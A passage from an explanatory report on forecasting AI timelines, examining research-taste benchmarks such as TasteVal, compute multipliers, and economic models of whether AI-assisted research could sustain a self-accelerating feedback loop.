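In this model, superintelligence means AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The substitution makes the median forecast for its arrival about 19 months earlier.

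Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", because they depend on several assumptions:

- Taste improves as fast per ECI point in frontier AI research as it does on TasteVal's small, quickly scored tasks.
- The rate since December 2025 will continue.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.
- Kokotajlo's other settings are right.

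The second assumption is particularly doubtful. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled only every 15.7 points, and part of the change may come from diminishing returns as models approached the experts' level. The 95% interval for the new rate, 3.1 to 8.8 points, includes Kokotajlo's value of about 8, so the measurement is consistent with his estimate. The jump from 51% to 88% is better evidence of how sensitive the model is to this one number. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model this period matter more than evidence about parameter values.

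### Other ways to fill the gap

Forecasters can ask experts, but the answers depend heavily on the question. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Effective computing power counts better software as well as more hardware. Nothing like this has happened before, so neither group had the feedback that makes expert intuition reliable.

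Extrapolating time horizons starts from measurements but requires two guesses. The first is the shape of the trend. With Kokotajlo's settings, replacing an accelerating trend with a steady exponential one delayed the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. A steady trend with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030. The second guess is how long the horizon must be. Kokotajlo was unsure whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. He would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, but the series of field studies this requires did not exist, and METR has since found that many developers are unwilling to work without AI.

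METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The simpler model's median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, even if AI never fully automates coding or develops superhuman research taste. If that is right, uncertainty about taste affects the date more than the eventual outcome. *TastyBench* suggests that researchers have studied taste less than engineering because automating engineering alone could speed up AI development to a worrying degree.

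Forecasters apply discounts for what their models leave out. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Forecasters can also discount for the messiness of real work, but the effect depends on whether the discount applies to the level of an ability or to its growth. Withholding the scoring function roughly halved the compute multiplier on TasteVal. If the multiplier doubles every three months, halving it delays any given level by three months, and a tenfold discount delays it by ten months. But if taste in messy research grows at half of TasteVal's rate, it takes 9.2 ECI points to double. That is slower than Kokotajlo's original setting, so using it instead would make a taste-only singularity less likely.

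### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to help with research for progress to keep accelerating without adding researchers or computing power. It measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.

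Their figures imply that each doubling of efficiency requires a doubling of research effort just to maintain the pace. A doubling of efficiency also makes models about 4.5 ECI points more capable. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which is about 15% per point with continuous compounding. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

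The actual benefit seems to be smaller. Studies around the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 found no clear benefit from AI, while Anthropic's staff more recently reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues spread this increase over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.5. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true benefit may be even lower. However, 9% is an average over the period, and they think the benefit per point has been rising.

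The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of a tenfold annual increase for the whole training process. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

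Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste for future work, so Jaffe and Sherburn tried adding it. A compute multiplier that doubles every 4.6 ECI points makes experimental computing power about 15% more productive per point, which is almost exactly at the threshold. But this gain is weighted by the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. In a fully automated lab, taste and the other benefits of better models would sustain the loop under most plausible values. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments accounted for more than about 30% of spending.

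AI companies were probably well above that 30% when the available estimates were made. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments. The balance may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

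Progress could also come in spurts. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by just under half. Further gains are then small until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow, verifiable skills than across all skills, at least in the near term. They also think AI might become much better at optimising algorithms while remaining weak at taste.

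Other researchers disagree about the structure of the models. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden treat better software as an increase in the amount of thinking available for research, while computing power for experiments stays constant. The AI Futures Project considers the quality of research taste a more natural unit than the number of additional workers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that recent economic models make runaway growth look too easy because they neglect generation time, the time each pass through the feedback loop takes. If every new generation of AI took at least three months to build, progress could still be faster than exponential, but it could not reach infinity on a particular date.

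### When a proxy deserves a place in a forecast

A forecaster who wants to use a test of research taste should check whether it agrees with other tests of taste. So far, such tests have mainly been compared with measures of general capability. TasteVal's multiplier follows the ECI closely (R² = 0.95 with separate trends before and after December 2025), and Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons also tracked the ECI until METR's task suite saturated. But newer models do better at almost everything, so a test could follow the ECI without measuring anything specific to taste. It would be more informative to check whether models that do unusually well on TasteVal for their ECI score also do unusually well on TASTE. The results so far look different, since Claude Fable 5.1 did about as well as the best experts on TasteVal while Fable 5 fell well short of researchers on TASTE. This may be because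 the two tests cover different parts of taste.

A good proxy should also predict real-world results. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier is nearly three times that of Opus 4.8, so a research team that let Opus 5.5 choose its experiments should need much less computing to reach the same results than a team that used Opus 4.8. A company could test this by randomly assigning the two models to similar projects, but no such trial seems to have been published. Related proxies give some reason for caution. Reviewers' ratings of ideas poorly predicted how the ideas turned out, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed automatic tests.

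Surveys could provide some of this information more cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposes dividing AI research into a standard list of tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run next, and asking researchers how much AI helps with each. Answers about specific tasks would be easier to compare with a test of taste than a single figure for overall productivity would be, although METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

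Researchers have applied only one of these checks, stability under messier conditions, directly to a measure of taste. On the four TasteVal tasks without a scoring function, Opus 5.0's multiplier was 9.5 times that of Opus 4.5, about the same lead as the 8 times on the standard versions. This is encouraging for forecasts that rely on the growth rate, but with so few tasks, either model's multiplier could have fallen by anywhere from 0% to more than 80%.

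Jaffe and Sherburn rated their standard tasks at 7.5 on METR's 16-factor messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. But even the messy versions were much tidier than frontier research. TasteVal lacks some of the factors that matter most in a large lab, such as coordinating with others in real time. Running more models on the messy tasks would give a better estimate of how fast taste improves on tasks without a clear score, and adding new sources of mess would show whether that rate holds when tasks are messy in other ways.
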